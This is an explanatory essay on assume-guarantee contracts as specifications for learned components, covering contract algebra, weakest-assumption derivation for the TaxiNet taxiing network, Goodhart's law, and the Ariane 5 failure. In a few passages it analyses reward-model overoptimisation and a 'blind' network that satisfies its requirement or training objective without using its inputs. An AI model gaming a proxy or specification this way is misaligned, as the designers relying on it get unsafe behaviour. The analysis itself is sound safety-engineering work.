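# Assume-guarantee contracts as interface specifications for learned AI components

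## What a contract says, and why learned components need one

An assume-guarantee contract specifies one part of a larger system. The assumption describes the conditions under which the part will operate, and the guarantee describes how the part must behave as long as those conditions hold. Engineers developed such contracts for aircraft, cars and other machines whose parts come from many suppliers. More recently, researchers have applied them to learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from written rules. Training pushes a component towards a measurable score that only stands in for what the designers want, so the component can score well without doing what they want. Hand-written parts mostly lack this problem. A contract's value depends on how far it can limit the resulting damage and on what remains of the guarantee when conditions fall outside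 the assumption.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical carmaker whose regulator requires automatic emergency braking to keep the car at least x metres from the car in front in at least y% of cases, with statistical confidence z. In this system, perception estimates the distance to the car ahead, control turns the estimate into a throttle or brake signal, and the actuator carries out the signal. Perception takes the median of three sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees a bounded error if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees one if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor is a camera with a machine-learning model, which the carmaker expects to work well but which comes with no guarantee.

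The carmaker could simulate the whole car thousands of times and count the near misses. That gives a probability for the whole car, which may be all the regulator wants but is not much use to the people building the parts. If the car comes too close in 9% of runs, they can't tell from that figure whether the camera team should halve its error or the control team should brake earlier, so neither team has a target. Vin and colleagues also point out that any change to the system invalidates all the earlier tests, which is a serious drawback when one part is a model that its builders keep retraining.

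The alternative is to write down what each part must deliver. Perception delivers a distance within a fixed error bound. Control brakes fully whenever that distance falls below a danger threshold, which depends on speed. The actuator cuts the speed by a given amount when it receives a full-brake signal. The perception team can then aim for the error bound, and the control team can design around it. *Pacti* (2023) describes a tool that can take the contracts for a self-driving vehicle and its controller and calculate the contract that the object detector has to meet.

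In the braking study, the split also gave a stronger guarantee. The radar's and the laser's rated conditions both held in 35% of the scenarios. In those scenarios the median of the three readings lies within the bound whatever the camera reports, because two of the three already do. A proof covered those cases, so all the simulation time went to the other 65%. After eight hours, Vin and colleagues could show that the car kept its distance with probability at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system for the same time at the same confidence. This is not yet a result about learned perception, because the simulated camera reported the true distance plus a little Gaussian noise, which is much easier to handle than the errors of a neural network on a wet road at dusk.

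### The pair (A, G)

Contracts can be defined mathematically using only sets. In *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) start from behaviours, or runs, each of which is a history of every input and output variable at the interface. A component M is the set of behaviours it can show. Its environment E is everything outside it that supplies its inputs or receives its outputs, including other components, and is also a set of behaviours. Connecting the two means intersecting them, so M ∩ E contains the behaviours that can occur when M runs inside E.

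A contract is a pair (A, G) of such sets, with A the assumption and G the guarantee.

- M satisfies the contract (or conforms to it) when M ∩ A ⊆ G. Every behaviour of M that falls under the assumption also falls under the guarantee.
- E is an admissible environment when E ⊆ A. This condition is explicit in the account by Incer Romeo (2022), in *The Algebra of Contracts*.

If both hold, then M ∩ E ⊆ M ∩ A ⊆ G, so every behavior of the assembled system satisfies the guarantee. The definitions are chosen so that people can check M without knowing E, and vice versa.

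Take an estimator that should report the distance to the car ahead with an error of at most 0.5 m in daylight. For simplicity let a behaviour be a single moment: the lighting, the true distance d and the estimate e. Then A is the set of daylight behaviours and G is the set where |e − d| ≤ 0.5. Suppose the actual component errs by up to 0.4 m in daylight and by up to 3 m at night. Its behaviours do not all lie in G, but the daylight ones do, so it conforms. (Lighting is a realistic condition to single out. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) studies TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system for keeping aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway, and splits the network's data into bright and dark images in order to model its errors separately for each.)

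The contract does not restrict behaviour at night, so adding every night behaviour to the guarantee does not change which components conform. This replaces G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of all behaviours outside A, and gives the saturated form of the contract. For the estimator, the saturated guarantee is "the error is at most 0.5 m, or it is not daylight". A component M conforms exactly when M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, so G ∪ ¬A is itself the largest conforming component.

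Incer Romeo notes that different contracts can have the same saturated form, so saturation can lose part of what the designers wrote. Suppose they had written "at most 0.5 m in daylight and at most 2 m at night" but had left the assumption at daylight. Saturation would remove the night clause, because the saturated guarantee allows any behavior outside A. Designers who want a weaker guarantee for the dark have to widen the assumption first.

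Refinement compares two contracts. The contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) when A ⊆ A′ and G′ ∪ ¬A′ ⊆ G ∪ ¬A: it assumes no more and promises no less. Every component that conforms to the new contract then conforms to the old one, and every environment that was admissible stays admissible, so a supplier can swap one for the other without asking anybody. Here are three offers to replace the estimator's contract:

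- *Daylight or dusk, error at most 0.3 m.* This refines the original, with a wider assumption and a tighter bound.
- *Daylight or dusk, error at most 0.3 m in daylight and 0.8 m at dusk.* This refines it too, although 0.8 is more than 0.5, because the original offered nothing at dusk. Comparing G′ with G directly would wrongly reject it, which is why the definition uses the saturated guarantees.
- *Dry daylight, error at most 0.1 m.* This does not refine it. The bound is five times tighter, but a buyer who relied on the original in the rain now has no guarantee at all.

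For learned components, the offer that covers only dry daylight needs the most scrutiny, because narrowing the test conditions is often the easiest way to improve a test result.

### Two readings of the assumption

The definitions don't specify who is responsible for ensuring that the assumption A holds. In *OCRA*, a paper on a tool for checking refinement, Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta distinguish two traditions. Much of the verification literature treats a contract as only an implication that if A holds, so does the guarantee. When A does not hold, the implication is true whatever the component does, so neither the component nor its environment has violated the contract. In contract-based design, A is also an obligation on the environment. If the environment does not meet A, the component is incompatible with that architecture, and the design is faulty even though the component has not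 violated its contract.

The estimator's contract assumes daylight and guarantees an error of at most 0.5 m. Another contract could assume nothing and guarantee that "if it is daylight, the error is at most 0.5 m". Exactly the same components satisfy both, so as implications they are the same contract. Under the obligation reading they differ, because the first rules out installing the estimator in a car that drives at night, while the second allows this but guarantees nothing about the error after sunset. This difference is also why refinement needs the condition A ⊆ A′. If contracts were only implications, inclusion between the saturated guarantees would be enough.

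The choice of where to put a condition also arises with language models. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that the environment supplies valid authorisation from a policy service, and the guarantee is that the agent keeps refunds within the authorised limit. A customer's refund request belongs inside the guarantee, as a trigger, because it is an ordinary event that creates an obligation for the agent.

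The implication reading suits statistics but needs care. Vin and colleagues count a run as satisfying a contract whenever A ⇒ G is true, so a run in which the assumption fails counts as a success. A contract whose assumption almost never held would be satisfied in close to 100% of runs. Satisfying a contract only because its assumption is false is one kind of vacuous satisfaction; the other comes from a guarantee that rules out nothing important. A partial safeguard, used in *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), is to restrict assumptions to a component's inputs and guarantees to its outputs. If an assumption could mention outputs, a component could satisfy the contract without meeting its guarantee by making the assumption false.

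For learned components, treating an assumption as an obligation on the environment seems like the better default, because someone then has to ask whether the car will drive at night. But designers can't enforce every assumption. They can require neighbouring components to satisfy one, and they can decide where and when the system operates, but they can't control the weather. For conditions like that, someone has to plan what the system does when the assumption fails.

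### Where contracts come from

The idea began with ordinary programs. In 1949 Alan Turing suggested that a programmer should annotate a routine with assertions that someone else could check one by one. In the late 1960s Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare turned this into a logic. A Hoare triple {A} c {B} means that if A holds before the program c runs, B holds afterwards. In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer built the same pattern into the programming language Eiffel as preconditions and postconditions, and called it a contract.

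A before-and-after statement suits a program that starts, computes and stops, but a braking system keeps reacting to its environment for as long as the car is on. For programs that run side by side, Cliff Jones introduced rely/guarantee conditions, which state what interference a process can tolerate from other processes and what interference it may cause them. Amir Pnueli applied temporal logic to programs, using formulas that describe whole histories of a program's behaviour. In 1985, he and David Harel defined a reactive system as one that maintains an ongoing relation with its environment. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport then worked out how to combine specifications that divide responsibility between a component and its environment.

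Benveniste and colleagues applied these ideas to system design for industrial reasons. Aerospace and car companies had begun buying entire subsystems from suppliers, and errors surfaced late, during integration, when they were expensive. A contract specified who was responsible for what. The standard treatment is now the monograph *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018), which includes a chapter relating these contracts to Jones's conditions.

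Most of this work assumes that someone can state what a component should do before it is built, which is often not the case for neural networks. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, observe that engineers typically train such networks from labelled data without any formal requirements. A contract for a learned component therefore tends to be written separately from training, and writing it proves nothing about the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that the contracts it recommends document the expected conditions and intended properties, often in probabilistic terms, and are not formal guarantees by themselves.

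### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Training uses a score instead of a specification. The braking system's true objective is to avoid hitting the car in front and, presumably, to avoid braking unnecessarily. A single camera image can't show whether the system meets that objective, so the camera team trains its model to minimise the average distance error on a labelled set of images. That average is the proxy, a measurable score used in place of the true objective.

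Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true objective once somebody optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms:

- **Regressional:** the proxy is the true objective plus noise, so picking the highest score also picks lucky noise.
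- **Extremal:** optimisation moves the system out of the region where people observed the relationship, and there it no longer holds.
- **Causal:** acting on the proxy does not move the true objective, because the link between them ran through something else or the action itself broke it.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the proxy.

Some regressional loss is unavoidable with any inexact measure. If true quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, on average half of a model's lead in score is luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the length of a chatbot's answers as an example of the causal form. Long answers may correlate with good ones because both come from having something informative to say, so a model that learns to write at length scores higher without being any better. The paper excludes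 the adversarial form from its experiments, on the ground that its models were too weak for it, and warns that its results may not hold for sufficiently capable models.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising the proxy is merely useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which one occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between proxy and goal, with long tails favouring harm. A contract therefore most needs to bound rare, very large gaps.

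The true objective is defined for the whole car, but each team needs a score that it can compute without assembling everyone else's work, so every part gets its own local proxy. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) argues that mean average precision, the usual score for object detectors, can penalise two errors equally even when they matter differently for driving, and proposes a score based on how detections affect the planned route. That may not be an improvement. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared detection scores with driving performance in a simulator and found that mean average precision correlated highly with performance, a variant adapted to driving correlated even more highly, and the planner-based scores it tested correlated markedly less. So a local proxy can be quite good, but a correlation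 across a set of existing detectors doesn't show what happens once a team starts selecting hard for the score.

A second problem is that local proxies go stale. In *Optimas*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) study systems that chain language models, search tools and other components. They argue that components optimised well individually may still work together badly, because upstream components are optimised without information about which outputs help those downstream. *Optimas* therefore learns a local reward for each component, such that an output with a higher local reward also leads, on average, to a better result for the whole system. Updating any component can break this property. The same output from an upstream component may then lead to a different final result, and downstream components receive inputs unlike those on which their rewards were learned. *Optimas* therefore keeps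 re-fitting the rewards and accepts a change only if it improves the overall score on a small validation set. Across five systems, it beat the baselines by 11.92% on average. In contract terms, a local proxy carries an unwritten assumption that the rest of the system stays the same.

An estimator can have a low average error and still violate its contract. One that errs by 0.2 m on 99% of daylight images and by 5 m on the rest has an average error of about 0.25 m, so training on the average would select it over one that errs by 0.3 m on every image. Only the second satisfies the contract with the 0.5 m bound. A contract might limit the damage from a proxy in this way. But the 0.5 m bound is itself a local stand-in, chosen because the controller can brake in time if it holds, and the conformance check becomes one more proxy if the camera team starts training against it.

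## Deriving the guarantee from what the rest of the system needs

If the 0.5 m bound on the estimator's error is too loose, the car can crash even though every part meets its contract, and if it is too tight, the camera team rejects networks that would have been safe. A single bound also treats all errors of the same size alike. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives the example of a network that classifies traffic lights, where reading green as yellow may be tolerable but reading red as green is not.

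That paper started from the network and looked for properties it could prove. For a network that advises drones on avoiding collisions, it found 177 small regions of input space with a provable guarantee. In 125 of them the network always gives the right advice, and in the other 52 it never gives certain kinds of wrong advice. How such results could be used to show that the aircraft is safe remained an open problem. In 2023 Păsăreanu and colleagues started instead from the rest of the system. Engineers can usually model the controller and the vehicle well, so they can leave out the network, allow any output in its place, and calculate which outputs would lead to an accident. The guarantee needed from the network is then that it never produces those outputs.

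### The proof rule

Split the system into two parts. M1 contains the conventional components, here the controller and the physical aircraft. M2 contains the network and the camera that feeds it. P is the safety property that the whole system must satisfy. The basic assume-guarantee rule is:

*If M1 satisfies P under the assumption A, and M2 satisfies A, then M1 and M2 together satisfy P.*

In the usual notation, the two premises are ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩, and the conclusion is ⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨P⟩, where "true" means no assumption. In terms of sets, M1 conforms to the contract (A, P) and M2 is an admissible environment for it, so M1 ∩ M2 ⊆ P follows as before.

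The terminology is confusing because A is both the controller's assumption that it will get usable estimates and the network's guarantee that it will provide them. "Assumption generation", as the literature calls it, therefore produces a guarantee for the learned component. The rest of this section uses "requirement" for A.

The assumption in the second premise is "true", so the learned part must meet its requirement unconditionally. Because the camera belongs to M2, the requirement applies even with fog, glare or worn paint. No real network can meet it, so designers who want a realistic contract have to add the conditions under which it applies themselves.

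Many different requirements would make the rule work. A very strict one makes the first premise easy to prove and the second nearly impossible. The best choice is the one that rules out the least. M1 ∩ ¬P is the set of behaviours that M1 can show and that break P, and the requirement has to exclude all of these and nothing else:

A\* = ¬(M1 ∩ ¬P)

A\* is the weakest assumption. For any network M2, M2 ⊆ A\* holds exactly when M1 ∩ M2 ⊆ P, so every network that meets A\* is safe, and A\* excludes no safe network. A hand-picked error bound normally ensures safety but also excludes some safe networks. A network whose error exceeds 0.5 m may still never cause a crash, whereas one that violates A\* breaks P in at least one possible run.

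### Computing the weakest assumption

The formula can't be used directly, because a full behaviour of M1 includes events such as steering commands, which the network neither sees nor produces. The requirement should mention only what passes between M1 and the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute it using finite-state machines with named transitions. An *estimate* is a report from the network, a *command* is an instruction from the controller, and an *actual* is the aircraft's move to a new true position. Their algorithm adapts one that Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer published in 2002 for ordinary software.

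Before running it, they check M1 with perfect perception, where every estimate equals the truth. If the aircraft leaves the taxiway even then, the fault lies in the controller and no network can repair it. After that they go to the opposite extreme and let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Compose M1 with the complement of P. The complement is a machine that enters an error state as soon as a run breaks P. Then hide every action outside the interface, including the commands.
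2. Propagate the error backwards. If a hidden action or a movement of the aircraft leads from some state into the error state, that state becomes an error as well, and so on back. The network can't cancel a movement that the controller has already ordered, so the error has to move back to the estimate that caused it.
3. Determinise. Because of the hiding, one visible sequence may now lead to several possible states. Merge them into one, and treat the merged state as an error if any member is one. A sequence counts as safe only if it is safe in every case.
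4. Complete the machine. M1 can never perform some of the visible sequences. Send these to an extra state from which anything may follow, so that the requirement doesn't restrict them.
5. Remove the error state and every transition into it. The machine that remains accepts the safe sequences and no others.

The 2002 algorithm propagated errors back over hidden actions only. The new version also propagates them back over the aircraft's movements, because otherwise the network could satisfy the requirement simply by not reading where the aircraft is.

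### An aircraft on a taxiway

TaxiNet takes a picture of the taxiway as input and returns the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its angle to the centreline in degrees. The safety property requires the aircraft to stay within 8 m of the centreline and never point more than 35 degrees away from it. Both limits came from the industrial partner.

Păsăreanu and colleagues divide each number into three bands. The position is centred within 2.7 m of the line, and left or right beyond that. The heading is straight within about 11.7 degrees, and otherwise points left or right. That gives nine possible estimates, but the controller has only three commands:

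| Command | Estimates that trigger it |
|---|---|
| Go straight | centred and straight; left but pointing right; right but pointing left |
| Turn right | left and straight; left and pointing left; centred and pointing left |
| Turn left | right and straight; right and pointing right; centred and pointing right |

The model of the aircraft is equally simple. If the aircraft is pointing straight and turns right, it moves one band to the right and ends up pointing right. If it then goes straight, it moves another band to the right, or off the taxiway if it is already in the right-hand band. If it turns left instead, it straightens out.

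M1 has 99 states in this version, and the requirement has seven, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach in the model. (It can't reach the left band while pointing right, or the right band while pointing left.) The aircraft starts centred and straight, where no single command can cause an accident, so the network may report anything. Suppose that it wrongly reports "centred and pointing left". The controller turns right, which puts the aircraft in the right-hand band, pointing right. The mistake is harmless, but now only a left turn is safe, so the network's next estimate must be one of the three in the table's last row.

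The same calculation works with narrower position bands, though the heading keeps its three bands throughout:

| Position bands | Possible outputs | States in M1 | States in the requirement | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

The requirement stays small, always with two fewer states than the number of outputs, but the time needed to calculate it grows quickly. Going from 51 bands to 101 made the calculation 28 times slower, and a third output such as speed would multiply the combinations again. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping outputs that the controller treats alike, which should help a good deal in a system like this one, where nine estimates lead to only three commands.

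### A rule for single images

The seven-state requirement restricts sequences of estimates, so a tester needs images in the order in which the aircraft would see them. Most test sets aren't like that. A second algorithm therefore extracts rules that apply to one image at a time. It goes through the states from which some estimate leads to an error, collects the estimates that don't, and pairs them with the true position that led there. One of the resulting rules is:

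*If the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m right of the centreline and points between 11.66 and 35 degrees to the right, the network must report "right and pointing right", "right and straight" or "centred and pointing right".*

Only the first of these reports is correct, but the other two errors are harmless because the controller turns left in all three cases. So the network may be off by at most one band, in either position or heading but not both. Any other report makes the controller go straight, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway, or turn right, which takes it past 35 degrees. The industrial partner has used these rules to help set requirements for the network.

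A network that obeys all the single-image rules also meets the seven-state requirement, but a network can meet that requirement without obeying the rules. One example is a network that ignores its camera and always reports "centred and straight". In the model, the aircraft starts centred and straight and the controller keeps it going straight, so nothing goes wrong and the network meets the weakest requirement. However, it breaks the rule above when a tester shows it a picture taken from the right-hand side with the aircraft pointing right. "Weakest" means that the requirement includes nothing beyond what is necessary for P to hold in the modelled world. If that world contains no gusts and P doesn't include following the line, a network that ignores its camera is acceptable.

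### How often TaxiNet breaks the requirement

Nobody can prove that TaxiNet meets the requirement, because a proof would need a mathematical model of the camera and everything it might see, so Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated how often it fails. They ran the network on 11,108 images from the industrial partner and recorded, for each true band, how often it reported each band. They then used PRISM to calculate probabilities in a model that combined these frequencies with the controller, the aircraft and a monitor that stops the system when the network's estimates violate the requirement.

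PRISM confirmed that the monitored aircraft never breaks either limit. It also showed that, for both versions of the network tested, the probability of at least one violation tends to 1 as the run gets longer, but rises much more slowly for the more accurate version. If there is always some chance of a violation within the next few steps, this probability tends to 1 however good the network is. Whether a network is usable therefore depends on how quickly the probability rises.

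According to the published frequencies, when the aircraft is straight, the network reports that it is pointing left 30% of the time. From the centreline, this makes the controller turn right at about 29% of steps. The aircraft is then on the right and pointing right, where the rule above applies. Under the model's assumption that errors in position and heading are independent, about 31% of the estimates in this state are exactly right and about 74% obey the rule, while the other 26% violate the requirement. Starting from the centreline, the model's average time to the first violation is roughly 15 estimates.

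An aircraft that stops after 15 pictures is safe but not very useful. Pasareanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* makes the same point about the monitor, which keeps the system safe by preventing it from operating. The model also treats errors as independent, but consecutive pictures of the same stretch of taxiway probably share their errors, so the real figure could be quite different.

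The requirement is also all-or-nothing. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* argues that contracts of this type cannot quantify how safe the system is when a component doesn't meet them, which is the normal case for TaxiNet. It instead calculates the probability of an accident directly from measured error frequencies, using separate frequencies for bright and dark images. TaxiNet classifies the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones, so frequencies from a mixed set would not accurately describe either condition.

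### What the derivation takes on trust

The theorem that the requirement admits every safe network and no unsafe one applies only to the finite-state model. On the real aircraft, the requirement could exclude a safe network or admit an unsafe one.

Suppose the aircraft is 2.8 m right of the line and points 12 degrees right, and the network reports 2.6 m and 11 degrees. The estimate is very close, but both numbers fall in a different band from the true values, so the report becomes "centred and straight" and breaks the rule. In the model, the aircraft then leaves the taxiway on the next step, even though the real aircraft is still more than 5 m from the edge.

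The opposite mistake, accepting an unsafe network, is worse. In the model, a centred and straight aircraft stays that way as long as it goes straight, but "straight" includes a heading of 11 degrees. At 5 m/s, an aircraft with that heading drifts sideways by almost a metre every second and crosses the 8 m limit in under nine seconds, while a blind network that reports "centred and straight" meets the requirement at every step. Narrower position bands wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from the heading bands and from how the model moves the aircraft. A sound version would need a model that includes wind and every movement the real aircraft could make, and its requirement would be stricter. Work on *perception contracts*, which fit the requirement to data, uses continuous states instead of bands. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes the weakest assumption as the analogue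 of these contracts.

The full requirement mentions both the estimates and the aircraft's true position, but the monitor can't observe the true position, which is what the network is there to estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also generate a requirement over the estimates alone, and prove that hiding the true position can only make the requirement stricter. A sequence of estimates now has to be safe for every true position consistent with it.

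In the taxiing model, this loses nothing, because the starting point is known and the aircraft responds predictably, so the monitor can work out the true position from the commands that the estimates must have triggered. This dead reckoning fails as soon as the aircraft moves in a way the model didn't predict. It also requires a known starting point. If the aircraft might start either on the left pointing left or on the right pointing right, it must turn right in the first case and left in the second. No estimate is safe in both, so the requirement rejects every possible network. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that this can happen in general.

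Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, apply a probabilistic version of this idea to the same taxiing problem. Their network outputs a set of possible states, sized using labelled images so that it contains the true state with a chosen probability. The system then permits an action only if it is safe enough for every state in the set. This doesn't depend on dead reckoning, but it has its own version of the empty requirement, because sometimes no action is permitted and the aircraft has to stop or hand over to a pilot. The probability guarantee also requires the labelled images to represent the states that the aircraft will visit, and restricting its actions changes which states those are.

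Assuming perfect perception, they prove that if every permitted action has a risk of at most λ, and the aircraft starts safe and never gets stuck, the probability of an accident within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ at one in a thousand, that bound reaches 63% after a thousand steps, so keeping it low over a long taxi requires a much smaller λ.

### The requirement as a training target

Developers normally train a network like TaxiNet to match the true position as closely as possible. That target is another local proxy that doesn't account for how each error affects the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose two ways to train on the requirement instead, but leave both for future work. The single-image rules could replace the usual target, so that any harmless answer counts as correct. The seven-state requirement could serve as a target for unlabelled footage, which would avoid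 the work of labelling it.

The relaxed target should let training concentrate on the errors that matter, but training for accuracy also has advantages. The rules depend on one particular controller. If the control team changes it, an accurate network is still accurate, but a network trained on the old rules may have learned to make errors that are now dangerous. The rules also allow any answer when the aircraft is centred and straight, because every answer is safe there in the model. A network trained on the rules alone could answer at random in that position and send the aircraft weaving down the taxiway.

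No published experiment appears to have trained TaxiNet on its own derived rules, but several have tested similar ideas. For example, *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) calculates the risk that follows from each possible error in each state, which amounts to a graded version of the single-image rules. It uses this risk as an extra term in the training loss and to choose which situations need more training images, favouring those where a correct answer still makes a difference over those where a crash is already unavoidable. In 1,000 simulated encounters using a camera system that detects other aircraft, the extra loss term alone reduced near-collisions only slightly, the extra images alone by 33%, and both together by 37%. In a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, the loss term alone roughly doubled the time to failure. The idea therefore works, but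 in the realistic case most of the gain came from better-chosen data with ordinary labels.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) applied an approach of that second kind to TaxiNet. It collected images from situations in which the aircraft would eventually fail, added them to the original training set, and retrained the network. This improved both safety and taxiing performance. The retraining still targeted accuracy, and the analysis of the whole system determined only which images to add.

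The closest test of the relaxed target is by Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tuned an object detector in a driving simulator, with a controller that breaks no rules when it has perfect information. Four rules scored each drive, covering collisions, distance to obstacles, unnecessary braking and lack of progress. If a wrong detection led to no violation, training left it alone, and if it did, training corrected it. They compared this with training on accuracy and with a mixture of the two. Lower scores mean fewer or milder violations:

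| Training target | Violations, clear weather | Violations, fog |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 105.6 | 479.3 |
| Rules only | 76.5 | 129.4 |
| Mixture | 102.3 | 164.0 |

All three detectors had trained only in clear weather. In clear weather, the detector trained on rules recognised 84% of the vehicles ahead in its own lane, compared with 54% for the one trained on accuracy, but did somewhat worse on everything else (58% against 66%). This is a desirable trade. However, Fan and colleagues scored the detectors with the same four rules used in training, and they report one figure per condition without showing how much it varies between training runs. The advantage in clear weather may therefore be too small to take seriously, though the advantage in fog is large enough.

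*DeepDFA* (2026) and *Time to Reason* (2026) are relevant to the other proposal, training on unlabelled footage. Both train a network to recognise images when the individual images are unlabelled and only the rule governing the whole sequence is known. In *Time to Reason*, each sequence has one label that records whether it obeyed the rule. If the network misreads an image and therefore misclassifies the sequence, it can learn from the mismatch with that label.

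The taxiing proposal lacks that label. It would push the network towards estimates that satisfy the requirement on every sequence, which the blind network already does by always reporting "centred and straight". A network can therefore maximise this training objective without using the images. A team training on unlabelled footage would have to mix in labelled images, or recordings of runs that went wrong, to prevent this.

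## Stating the assumptions and fitting a contract to data

The requirement derived for TaxiNet still lacks conditions under which it applies, and these are hard to write for a component that takes images. A radar's manufacturer can specify a minimum width for the car ahead, but not even the people who trained a neural network can list every property of an image that affects its output.

Designers name a few conditions and rely on data to cover the rest. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026), which uses contracts to correct a car's estimates while it drives, relies on domain experts to pick the dominant factors, such as rain and fog. For everything the experts don't name, the assumption is that the images in use resemble the test images. Designers often leave this assumption unwritten, although it may account for most of the risk.

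Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Assumptions about perception were often underspecified, and the papers rarely stated any about neural components. They counted only assumptions that could turn out to be false, so they left out statements like "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", because nothing would count as a violation. Contract writers can use the same test, which "good visibility" fails unless it is given as a distance in metres.

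### Four kinds of assumption

An assumption can restrict single inputs, the distribution of inputs, the order in which they arrive, or what other parts do with the output.

- **Single inputs:** "It is daylight and no rain is falling." One moment is enough to show whether this holds.
- **Distribution:** "The images in use come from the same distribution as the test images." No single image can violate this. With TaxiNet's accuracy on heading in bright and dark images (about 91% and 54%), a test set in which a tenth of the images are dark gives a score of about 87%. If half the images in use are dark, the score falls to about 73%, even though the testers had included both kinds. Any contract that promises a success rate needs an assumption of this kind.
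- **Sequence:** "The aircraft makes no sharp turns." Some perception software combines the current image with earlier ones, so the same image can lead to a good estimate after a gentle approach and a bad one after a sharp turn.
- **Use of the output:** "The controller turns left whenever the report is 'centred and pointing right'." The single-image rules for TaxiNet depend on this.

Li and colleagues treat an assumption as the condition under which a guarantee established for a model and its data also holds for the real system. Their example is the absence of distribution shift. If the distribution does shift, the mathematics is still correct but no longer applies to the system in use.

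### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the fault to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Its software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine was needed only to align the sensors before lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because on earlier rockets this had allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown.

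The routine converted the horizontal bias, a number that depends on horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit integer, which can be at most 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and the number didn't fit. The unit's processor then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

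The engineers had known that the conversion could fail for seven variables, but they protected only four to save processing time. They left the horizontal bias unprotected because they believed it was physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true on Ariane 4. The project partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit on that trajectory.

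In contract terms, two assumptions failed. One was that a single input would stay within a limit. The other was about how the output would be used. Shutting down makes sense only if a working backup can take over, which is reasonable to assume for random hardware faults but not for a software error that both units share.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argue that an explicit contract, like those built into Meyer's language Eiffel, would probably have prevented the crash. They say the routine should have had the precondition *horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias*. They accept that the engineers would probably have switched the check off in flight to save processing time. But their main argument is that reviewers on such a careful project would have compared every call with its precondition and noticed that the new rocket didn't meet it.

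Garlington (1997), who had worked on flight-control software since 1984, disagrees in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* and points out that the proposed precondition is itself wrong. It checks a number that is already an integer, but the failure happened during the conversion to an integer. It also has no lower limit, so a large negative number would pass. Engineers who thought an overflow practically impossible might never have written the precondition. Even if it had been correct, reviewers at the supplier couldn't have evaluated it, because they didn't have the Ariane 5 trajectory. Testing the integrated system on that trajectory would have exposed the fault without any contract.

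Jézéquel replied on a web page that also includes comments from Dewar, an advocate of the Ada language. Dewar agreed that clear interface requirements are valuable but found the claims for Eiffel unconvincing. Jézéquel conceded that contracts are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but he considered it necessary to check a component's specification before reusing the component somewhere new.

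That concession seems right, and it narrows the dispute considerably. Garlington's point about the missing trajectory is the most damaging to the original argument, since a written assumption achieves little if its readers don't know the new environment. But the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a "declaration of limitation", which is a stated assumption. It also warned against treating the unit as validated by its previous use on Ariane 4. Both remedies need someone who knows the new system to check the old assumptions against it, as the obligation reading of a contract requires.

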